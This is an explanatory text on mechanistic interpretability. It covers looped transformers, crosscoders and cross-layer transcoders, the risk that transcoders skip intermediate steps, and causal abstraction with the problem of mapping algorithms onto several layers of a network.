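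Looped language models apply the same idea to transformers. *LoopCD* (2026) describes Huginn, which has two layers at the start, four that it runs 32 times, and two at the end. It therefore has 8 layers of weights but runs $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layer steps. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that the looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. However, each additional loop adds much less than an additional block with its own weights would.

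Repeating the centre layer ruined Llama 2's performance because the model had not been trained for repetition. According to Sun and colleagues, the repeats pushed the internal state away from anything the later layers had learned to process. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) turns part of an ordinary model, OLMo-2 1B, into a shared core and continues training it, varying the number of passes at random from one training step to the next.

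Looped models make it hard to treat depth as a mechanistic level. Huginn runs the same four layers 32 times, so if later steps were at higher levels, each of those layers would be at 32 levels and would have to be above itself. Craver's account avoids this problem because it ranks activities. A heart valve's second opening isn't at a higher level than its first, because both are components of the heart's pumping over that period.

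The layers of a looped model may or may not do the same thing on each pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examined eight looped models and found that attention heads largely kept their roles from one loop to the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each loop goes through the stages that an ordinary model goes through once over its full depth. In these models, the stage depends on the position within the loop, not on the total number of steps so far. But *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes other looped models that send information to different sub-networks on different passes, so the same layers can compute different things.

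In a looped model, ablating a layer can mean deleting it entirely or skipping it on a single pass. Deleting one of Huginn's looped layers removes 32 steps, while skipping it on one pass removes only one. A layer could therefore be essential to the model even if skipping it once makes no visible difference.

The number of layers an algorithm needs is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a looped layer contained a previous-token head and an induction head. The induction head could use the previous-token head's output on the second pass. The algorithm would take two steps but need only one set of weights. The two passes would be separate components of the process, even though the same layer carried out both.

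## Features that persist across layers

Even in a model that runs each layer only once, the same feature can be present in successive layers. Researchers who list a network's components one layer at a time may therefore count that feature several times.

### Why neighbouring layers yield the same features

Researchers usually find features by training a second network on the activations of the network they are studying. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A *transcoder* works similarly, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can be used in place of the MLP's neurons. In both, a penalty during training keeps most features at zero on any given token.

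The simplest approach is to train one dictionary per layer, each independently of the others. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026), transcoders trained this way tend to learn a separate version of a feature at each layer, so a graph of the network has several nodes for what is conceptually one computation.

Features persist across layers partly because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) imagine two features that are present at five consecutive layers. From the middle layer onwards, a third feature, which the MLPs compute from those two, is also present. Separate dictionaries for each layer would contain 13 features in total, ten for the original pair and three for the new one. Most of the connections between them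 would show only that a feature is still there. An ideal description would have three features.

Features also persist because models need to amplify them. In many models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer. Each step rescales the stream before reading it, so a contribution of fixed size has less effect in later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that a model must therefore keep strengthening any information it still needs. They found features in many layers that do this.

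Several layers can also share a single step. Researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, which they call *superposition*. If a computation needs fewer steps than the network has layers, the neurons that carry out one step may be in different layers. For example, some of the neurons that detect "Copenhagen" might be in layer 3 and the rest in layer 4, all responding to the same earlier information.

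A component's location depends on why its feature appears in several layers. If the residual stream carries the feature along, the component is in the layer that wrote it, and dictionaries for later layers detect the same contribution again. If layers amplify the feature, several of them act in sequence on the same content. If layers share a step, the component is not in any single layer. Craver's definition allows all three cases.

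### One dictionary for several layers

A *crosscoder* replaces the separate dictionaries with a single one. It computes each feature's activation from several layers together, then uses those activations to rebuild every one of the layers. If $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, the list of feature activations $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat a^l$ are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

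ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has one activation but a separate output vector, called a decoder vector, for each layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features:

$$\sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat a^l\rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i}\rVert .$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors, so writing to more layers costs more.

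Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 sparse autoencoders, one per layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower evaluation loss, which suggests that the layers contain much redundant structure. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model. However, at large budgets it took about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

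Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many had a substantial presence in most or all layers. Their directions were more stable than chance would predict but still drifted considerably, even where a feature stayed strong. A crosscoder treats activity at different layers as the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs, whereas Yun and colleagues had earlier looked for the same direction at every layer. The drift suggests that the residual stream isn't just carrying these features along unchanged, since a vector that no layer modifies keeps its direction.

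*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains that *acausal* crosscoders reconstruct the same layers they take as inputs. A feature's activation can therefore depend on layer 18 and help reconstruct layer 1. This is fine for describing what the layers contain, but it can't represent the order of a computation, because layer 18 never affects layer 1 within a run.

### The cross-layer transcoder

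The *cross-layer transcoder* follows the order of the layers, since each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. A transcoder of this kind supplied the 30 million features that replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons in the two-digit addition case.

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compute the features at layer $\ell$, and from them the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$, as

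$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the output of the third MLP by adding the contributions of features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3, whereas a single-layer transcoder would use only the layer 3 features.

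The training objective has two parts, summed over all $L$ layers and the $N$ features of each:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a^\ell_i\big).$$

Here $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the experimenter chooses. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second term of the objective roughly counts the active features.

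Researchers can then build a *replacement model*, which runs the original network's attention heads but uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement had about 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with a token accuracy of 59%.

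A score of 50% leaves a large gap, and errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of each MLP's output as a constant and freeze the attention patterns. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but doesn't necessarily compute it the same way.

### Three copies in one node

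Suppose a three-layer network is processing the word "Copenhagen". The first MLP adds 4 units along a direction that represents the city. Each later MLP adds half the amount already there, so the second adds 2 and the third adds 3, for a total of 9.

| MLP | Units it adds | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Feature C1 writes 4 | Feature C writes 4 |
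| 2 | 2 | Feature C2 reads what C1 wrote and writes 2 | Feature C writes 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Feature C3 reads what C1 and C2 wrote and writes 3 | Feature C writes 3 |

The separate transcoders give a chain from C1 to C2 to C3. The cross-layer transcoder has one feature, which reads at layer 1 and has three decoder vectors. Both match every MLP output exactly.

Ameisen and colleagues found a longer version of this chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. On this prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing link is less likely to make researchers lose track of them.

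But the merged feature can give wrong predictions about interventions. If an experimenter removes the first MLP's contribution in the example, the second and third MLPs have nothing to amplify and each add 0, so the total is 0. The merged feature reads the stream before the first MLP acts, so it stays active and still writes 2 and 3, for a predicted total of 5.

Now suppose that all three MLPs recognise the city directly from the word's embedding, and add 4, 2 and 3. Removing the first contribution then leaves 5, as the merged feature predicts. The same transcoder fits both networks perfectly on ordinary text, although one contains a chain of three steps and the other a single step shared by three layers. Separate transcoders can make the opposite mistake and produce a graph with a chain that doesn't exist. The word's embedding and the first MLP's contribution always appear together on ordinary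 text, so C2 might learn to read the contribution even in the network whose second MLP reads only the embedding.

Merging also complicates experiments. If a researcher starts from a prompt without "Copenhagen" and adds the merged feature's outputs (4, 2 and 3) at successive layers while the amplifying network runs, the later MLPs respond by adding more. The second MLP adds 2 of its own, which brings the total to 8, and the third adds 4, which brings it to 15 instead of 9. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance and holding the MLPs to those values over a chosen range of layers.

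### When merging skips a real step

Merging copies of a feature simplifies a graph without removing any content, but a cross-layer transcoder can also remove an intermediate step in the computation. Suppose that on some prompt the first MLP writes "Tokyo", the second reads "Tokyo" and writes "Japan", and the third reads "Japan" and writes "yen". A faithful description has three features. A cross-layer transcoder could instead learn one Tokyo feature that writes "Tokyo" at the first layer, "Japan" at the second and "yen" at the third. It would match every MLP output on prompts like this one, but its graph would show Tokyo leading directly to yen, without Japan in between.

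The objective favours this shortcut. Suppose each decoder vector has length 1, each active feature has activation 1, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are both 1. Three separate features have a total penalty of $3\tanh(1) \approx 2.28$. A single feature that writes to all three layers has a joined vector of length $\sqrt{3}$, so its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt 3) \approx 0.94$. Even if the objective added up the lengths instead of joining the vectors, the single feature's penalty would be only $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$. Its penalty is lower mainly because the objective counts active features, which is also why the transcoder merges genuine copies. The crosscoder's penalty would be 3 for either description, so it would neither favour nor discourage the shortcut.

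*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests this objection on a small network whose algorithm is known. The transcoder can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations that gives the same outputs. In one version of the experiment, the network's first layer computed, for each of two pairs of inputs, whether exactly one input was on. The second layer checked whether both answers were yes. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised the relevant combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The network had only 16 possible inputs, which made such a lookup table easy to learn.

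The researchers also give preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour. When a model continued the text of a common software licence, the per-layer version showed general grammatical features for lists of verbs, along with some memorisation. The cross-layer version looked more like pure lookup from the earliest layers. At least one of the two is misleading, but nobody knows the model's true algorithm for that text, so it is unclear which. A concentration of features in early layers does not prove that the transcoder has skipped steps, since merging genuine copies of a feature would also move them to the layer where they begin.

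The shortcut has limits. A feature can only use information that is in the stream at its own layer and token position. If attention first brings two numbers together at layer 6, no feature that reads at layer 2 can represent their sum. Shortcuts also use up the dictionary. If 50 cities share a "Japan" feature and ten kinds of question use it, a direct route for every combination would take up to 500 features. The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to inactive features, but the dictionary has a fixed size, so common intermediate steps may still get their own features.

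### Replies and tests

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged the risk before the 2026 criticism. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. They say that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model in this respect.

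Chris Olah gives a possible defence in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), an informal note that predates the criticism. He argues that transcoders can diverge only so far from the original mechanism because they have to match the network's state after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. In the Tokyo example, the single feature reproduces the correct state after each layer, but it produces the third state without using the second.

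Per-layer transcoders can have this problem too. Olah trained one to imitate a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised and reproduced that input, although the original layer treated it like any other. Sparsity pressure again caused the problem, because it favoured using one memorised feature over three general ones. Olah largely removed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. He tested this only on the single-layer toy problem, and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. A similar constraint across layers might discourage skipped steps, because the third MLP in the Tokyo example responds to changes in "Japan" and not to changes in "Tokyo".

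Intervention experiments have so far given mixed support. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Transcoders trained layer by layer scored about the same, so this measure gives no strong reason to prefer either method.

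Goodfire compared its transcoder with a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to predict a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder found features for large numbers, and the most influential one reads its input at layer 8. When Goodfire added up everything this feature writes to later layers, its effect on the scores did not clearly depend on the starting year. It could favour 62 even with a starting year ending in 90. Goodfire measured each feature alone and chose the features from a single prompt, so the full set might still reproduce the dependence.

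Researchers usually test a graph by suppressing a feature and checking whether the predicted effects follow. This test can miss a skipped step, because suppressing "Tokyo" removes "yen" whether or not "Japan" comes in between. Ameisen and colleagues add that their method almost guarantees the predicted effect on directly connected features, so only the indirect effects are informative. A better test for the Tokyo case would change "Japan" to "Denmark" after the second MLP and leave "Tokyo" in place. If the third MLP then writes "krone", the intermediate step is real. The cross-layer graph has no "Japan" node, so the researcher would have to get the idea for this experiment from another source, such as a per-layer transcoder.

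The same kind of test can show whether a merged feature is one component. If three layers detect "Copenhagen" independently, their joint activity is a single component with a part in each layer. If the layers amplify one another, they can still form a component, but the merged node leaves out how its parts interact, so it is accurate for interventions on the prompt but not for interventions between the layers. A network need not have a single correct division into parts, so either the merged or the layer-by-layer description may be useful. However, a Tokyo feature that skips "Japan" leaves out a component of the process that produces "yen".

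## Formal accounts of how an algorithm maps onto several layers

A network might get from Tokyo to yen by finding the country and then its currency. This description of the algorithm includes no heads, features or layers, so to claim that a particular network follows it, researchers need a rule for matching the algorithm's steps to the network's parts. Two recent formal accounts provide such a rule, and both allow a step to span several layers.

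### Marr's levels in a neural network

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain David Marr's three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, such as decimal, and follows steps, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the steps. They want researchers to state which level a claim belongs to. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim, "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match" is an algorithmic claim, and "These neurons encode whether the subject is plural" is a claim about implementation.

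He et al. treat questions about layers, units and attention heads as implementation questions. On this view, all twelve layers of GPT-2 small belong to Marr's implementation level, and the last layer is no closer to the algorithmic level than the first.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, also recommend Marr's scheme, and warn against confusing its levels with physical scale or level of detail. A researcher can describe a network's implementation by neurons, circuits or whole modules, but none of these descriptions is an algorithm. They complain that many studies find a part that affects a behaviour without describing what the part does. For example, researchers had located factual knowledge in the middle MLPs of a GPT model, but a later study found that this location was a poor guide to where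 edits would change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the first researchers may have misdescribed what the MLPs do because they had not set out the whole sequence of steps.

Craver reads Marr's levels as levels of realization, so an algorithm is not a part of the hardware that runs it. His example of mistaking realization for causation comes from a cookbook that the philosopher Paul Churchland criticised. According to the book, microwaves set a soup's molecules moving, and friction between the molecules then heats the soup. But the motion of the molecules already *is* the soup's heat. Similarly, if two heads each write part of a total into the residual stream, together those writes are the network's storing of the total, and they don't cause a separate act of storing.

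The soup is also an example of many parts realizing one property together, which Craver calls micro-realization. Another example is attention heads in different layers jointly carrying out one step of an algorithm.

### What causal abstraction requires

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives conditions under which an algorithm is a correct simplification of a network. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities such as whether two names match.

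An *alignment* connects the two models. For each variable of the algorithm, the researcher chooses a set of network variables and a function that computes the algorithm variable's value from them. Each set must contain at least one network variable, and the sets must not overlap. The simplified account leaves out network variables that belong to no set. The definition allows the members of a set to be anywhere in the network.

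The two models then have to agree under intervention. Suppose an experimenter makes an intervention $i$ on the network $\mathcal{L}$, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. If $\tau$ stands for applying all the reading functions at once, the requirement is

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)} .$$

For a network to implement an algorithm, changing the network and then reading off the algorithm's variables must give the same values as making the matching change in the algorithm. Two quite different procedures can give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so agreement on those inputs is not enough.

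Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers built a small network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer hold the result for the first pair and the other four hold the result for the second. They did not assign the later hidden neurons to any variable.

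To test the alignment, one runs the network on a *base* input and copies in activations from its run on a *source* input, a method also called activation patching. In the base "triangle, triangle, triangle, square", only the second pair is mismatched, so the answer is False. In the source "square, triangle, triangle, triangle", the first pair is mismatched. Copying the first four neurons from the source should make both pairs count as mismatched, and the network does then answer True. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so each variable has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source. The network that Geiger and colleagues built agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

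Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### Adding three numbers with two heads

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing $S = a + b$ and then outputting $S + c$. In the network, a head in layer 1 writes $a$ into the residual stream, a head in layer 2 writes $b$, and a later step adds $c$ to their sum. Neither head's output contains $S$ on its own, so the alignment assigns $S$ to both outputs together, and its reading function adds them.

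Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing $S$ with its value from the source changes it from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

| Heads patched from the source | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Total passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Layer 1 only | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
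| Layer 2 only | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Patching both heads gives the algorithm's answer. Patching only one passes on a total of 6, which is the value of $S$ for neither input. (The output of 9 happens to equal the source's $S$, but the network reached it by adding 3 to 6.)

These results rule out the hypothesis that layer 1 alone holds $S$, since patching the layer 1 head would then have given 12. The hypothesis can also be rejected without patching, because that head writes the same number for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3). $S$ is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, so no function of the head's output could give $S$.

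The single-head patches don't count against the correct alignment because they match no intervention on $S$. Fixing one head's output still lets $S$ vary with the other's. The patches would match interventions in an algorithm with $a$ and $b$ as separate variables. Setting $a$ to 4 in that algorithm gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, as in the network.

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three operations. *Marginalization* drops variables, in this case every unit except the two heads, the inputs and the output. *Variable merge* combines several variables into one, such as the two heads' outputs into the pair (4, 5). *Value merge* treats different values as the same, such as (4, 5) and (3, 6), which both add up to 9. Value merge is valid only if nothing later in the network responds differently to the two pairs. If a unit in layer 3 added 1 whenever $a$ was even, (4, 5) and (3, 6)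 would lead to different outputs, and $S$ would not summarise the two heads correctly.

### Variables that take many steps to form

One variable of an algorithm can correspond to a long series of steps. Geiger and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Its passes are comparable to the layers of a network. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after the next, so the first place holds 2, then 1, and stays at 1 on all later passes. The researchers merge the variables for each place across all the passes into one variable, then keep only its final value. The resulting model has a single variable for each place in the sorted list.

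Merging across steps can create loops in the simplified model. Suppose a quantity $S$ depends on heads in layers 1 and 3. A head in layer 2 computes another quantity, $D$, from layer 1's output, and the layer 3 head uses $D$. In the algorithm, $S$ then affects $D$ and $D$ affects $S$, even though information in the network only moves forward. This cannot happen if each variable stays within one attention or MLP step, because every arrow then leads to a later step.

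A simplified model with a loop can still be correct, but it is harder to read as a list of instructions. A researcher could remove the loop by splitting $S$ into an early and a late version, but this would make the algorithm longer. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name all come before those that steer attention, which come before the name movers, so each step can span several layers without creating a loop.

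### When the mapping does the computing

Units often mix several quantities, so many alignments begin by translating activations into new coordinates. The experimenter translates the activations from both runs, copies one coordinate from the source run to the base run, and translates back. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any translation that loses no information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm, so the definition rules out almost nothing.

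Suppose a network computes $a \times b + c$, and its first layer copies the three numbers without multiplying any of them. A researcher translates the first layer's $a$ and $b$ into the coordinates $(a \times b,\; b)$, which can be reversed by dividing by $b$ as long as $b$ is not zero. For the base input (1, 2, 3) the new coordinates are (2, 2), and for the source input (4, 5, 6) they are (20, 5). Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (20, 2), which translates back to $a = 10$ and $b = 2$. The network then outputs 10 × 2 + 3 = 23. An algorithm that computes the product first and then adds $c$ would also output 20 + 3 = 23 if its product were replaced with the source's. The test therefore places the product in layer 1, although the multiplication took place in the researcher's translation.

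Neither input produces the value $a = 10$. Geiger and colleagues interpret only interventions whose values some input produces, but this rule still allows the test because the source input produces the copied coordinate, 20.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output. These assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If the activations still contain the whole input, the translation can compute any step of any algorithm from them, and it can then set the activations so that the network gives the required output.

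The experiments agree with the theorem. On the task with two pairs of shapes, non-linear translations reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. On the Mary-and-John task, randomly initialised language models could be aligned with the algorithm at 100% accuracy, although they cannot do the task. The smallest trained Pythia models also cannot do it, but could be aligned with the algorithm. Every intervention uses the translation, so the translation can supply an ability that the model lacks.

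In earlier experiments with linear translations, researchers found the algorithm's variables for the shapes task easier to locate in the first layer than in later ones. This difference disappeared with more powerful translations. Where a network appears to compute something may therefore depend on how powerful the researcher's method is.

### Limits on the mapping

Most researchers use linear translations, which amount to looking for directions in the activations. Sutter and colleagues say that the triviality does not arise with this restriction. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and they cite growing evidence that networks store some features non-linearly. They call the resulting choice a dilemma, because researchers may miss real structure if they use linear translations but can find any structure they like if they use unrestricted ones. Nobody has a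 principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

Even a linear translation can give a misleading alignment when the algorithm is itself linear. In the network that computes $a + b + c$, suppose an initial layer only copies the inputs. Translating $a$ and $b$ into their sum and difference gives (3, −1) for the base and (9, −1) for the source. Copying the sum from the source into the base and translating back gives 4 and 5, and the network outputs 12, as the algorithm requires. $S$ therefore appears to be present before either head has run. This method would not work for the product, but it shows that a successful alignment at some layer does not prove that the network has computed the variable by then.

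The triviality result is most damaging to claims that a network implements an algorithm when those claims rest on high accuracy alone. Comparisons are safer evidence, such as Sutter and colleagues' finding that the translation needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the Pythia models trained. If simple translations work on a trained model but fail on a copy with random weights, training must have made the difference, because the researcher's method is the same in both cases.

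The formal theory doesn't supply the missing limit on translations. Geiger and colleagues want interventions to be modular, which means that changes to different variables give the same result in any order, and that a second change to the same variable replaces the first. Any translation that loses no information yields interventions with these properties, including the one that multiplied $a$ by $b$. The limit has to come from evidence about how networks encode information, or from a preference for simpler explanations.

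### Several algorithms for one network

A second problem remains even when the mapping is simple. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same network.

The network that adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ is an example. It fits the algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ first, but it also fits the algorithms that start with $b + c$ or $a + c$, if the alignment pairs the corresponding units. The earlier inputs could not have told these apart. Each number in the source (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so patching any two of them gives 12. With the source (10, 20, 40), the results differ from pair to pair, but each algorithm still gives the right output for its own pair:

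- Starting with $a + b$ gives 30 + 3 = 33.
- Starting with $b + c$ gives 60 + 1 = 61.
- Starting with $a + c$ gives 50 + 2 = 52.

More experiments of this kind will not help, because the network's output is a plain sum and a sum has no preferred grouping.

The situation changes if a later layer multiplies the total by $c$, so that the network computes $(a+b) \times c$. A rival algorithm could compute $T = b \times c$ first and then add $a \times c$, which gives the same answer for every input. Suppose the experimenter assigns $T$ to the unit that writes $b$ and the unit that supplies $c$ to the later layer. Patching both from the source makes the network compute (1 + 20) × 40 = 840, whereas the rival algorithm with $T$ replaced gives 1 × 3 + 800 = 803, so the rival fails. The original algorithm passes because patching $a$ and $b$ gives 30 × 3 = 90 in both the network and the algorithm. In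 this example, $S$ counts as a step because of how the network combines the parts. Where parts only add up, as in Craver's aggregates, an intermediate total can be just one way of grouping the terms.

### Several networks for one algorithm

The relation is many-to-many, since one algorithm can also run on many networks. Sun and Toneva (2026) built examples of this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and turned each into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same procedure. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

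They also proposed a way to tell whether two models share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a model's internal states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score ranges from 0, when the variant is always closer, to 1, when it is closer only half the time and so the comparison can't tell the models apart. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01.

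For the Mary-and-John task, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This matches earlier circuit research, which found that Pythia models of all sizes solve the task in the same way but differently from GPT-2, and that larger models use more components for the same algorithm. The number of heads, and probably the number of layers, that an algorithm occupies therefore depends on the particular network.

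The method still depends on circuit research, because one has to know which components are irrelevant before altering them. If a search has missed some of the relevant components, changes assumed to be harmless may not be.

### Diagrams that researchers can redraw

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) starts from the division of a model into parts. It describes the model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, together with the function that each box computes. It calls the diagram the *syntax* and the functions the *semantics*. An explanation of the model must be consistent, meaning that labelling the boxes by their place in the diagram gives the same result as labelling them by what they compute.

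Layers are one way to draw the diagram of a network's computation, but Gauderis and colleagues see no guarantee that they are the right way. They point out that people can flatten several layers into fewer or spread a computation over more, so depth is "an implementation choice". For example, a layer that doubles its input followed by one that triples it does the same as a single layer that multiplies by six. They also cite circuits that cross layers, and conclude that the basic units of computation are functional, not architectural.

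*Compressive refinement* improves a diagram by rearranging the model into simpler parts without changing what it does. For example, a model might identify both an animal and its colour. In the original diagram, both tasks run through the same boxes. The refined diagram has separate boxes for each task, so its explanation can be much shorter.

The choice between diagrams depends on description length. The cost of an explanation has two parts:

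$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the explanation} + \text{length of the corrections it needs}.$$

Suppose a model adds two single digits and gets 3 of the 100 sums wrong. One could explain it by listing all 100 answers, or by saying that it adds and listing the three exceptions. The second explanation is far shorter and just as accurate. Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum accuracy and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it. They also require each box's explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct the box's function within a tolerance, which rules out true but vague explanations such as "a mathematical function."

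This requirement seems to answer the triviality result. The label "This layer detects the repeated name" would not let anyone reconstruct what a layer with random weights computes, and adding the complicated translation that makes the label fit would make the explanation far longer. The framework therefore penalizes complexity in the mapping.

Choosing the shortest description does not remove every ambiguity, because the three ways of adding $a$, $b$ and $c$ have equally short descriptions. Length also depends on who is reading, so Gauderis and colleagues substitute a measure that a computer can calculate. Compression can also hide a step. Refinement, as they outline it, is meant to preserve the model's input-output behaviour, but a diagram can do that while skipping a step the original takes. For example, the single Tokyo feature that writes "yen" directly is shorter than the chain through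 "Japan" and gives the same outputs on ordinary prompts. Reconstructing every box of the refined diagram would not reveal the omission, because the missing box is only in the original.

### Whether realization needs parts and wholes

One description of a system can realize another without any hierarchy of parts. Geiger and colleagues mention a model of computer hardware operating on bits and a model of the assembly code it runs, both of which describe the entire process. Such mappings can be chained, so a third model could describe the program in a more abstract language. This would give three levels of realization, but nothing at one level would be a part of anything at another. A single unit can also realize a variable. If one neuron is active exactly when two names match, its activity alone represents the match.

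When several units realize one variable, the relation between part and whole applies again. In the example with $S$, what each head writes is part of what the pair does. The pair's joint activity also realizes the step "compute $a + b$", but realization relates two descriptions of the same activity, so the step is not a further whole above the pair. Since the pair's total is a plain sum, Craver would place it near the aggregate end of his spectrum. The two heads that continue a repeated pattern are closer to a mechanism, because the second can find its target only by using what the first wrote.

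Algorithms also have nested steps. "Add $a$ and $b$" is a step in "add three numbers", and it contains the smaller steps of fetching $a$ and fetching $b$. One alignment cannot show this nesting, because the sets of network variables must not overlap. If the layer 1 head belongs to $S$, it cannot also belong to a separate variable for $a$. Showing both levels requires two alignments, a fine one with $a$ and $b$ as separate variables and a coarse one with only $S$. Merging the variables of the fine algorithm gives the coarse one. The two heads are in different layers, but the merging does not depend on that.
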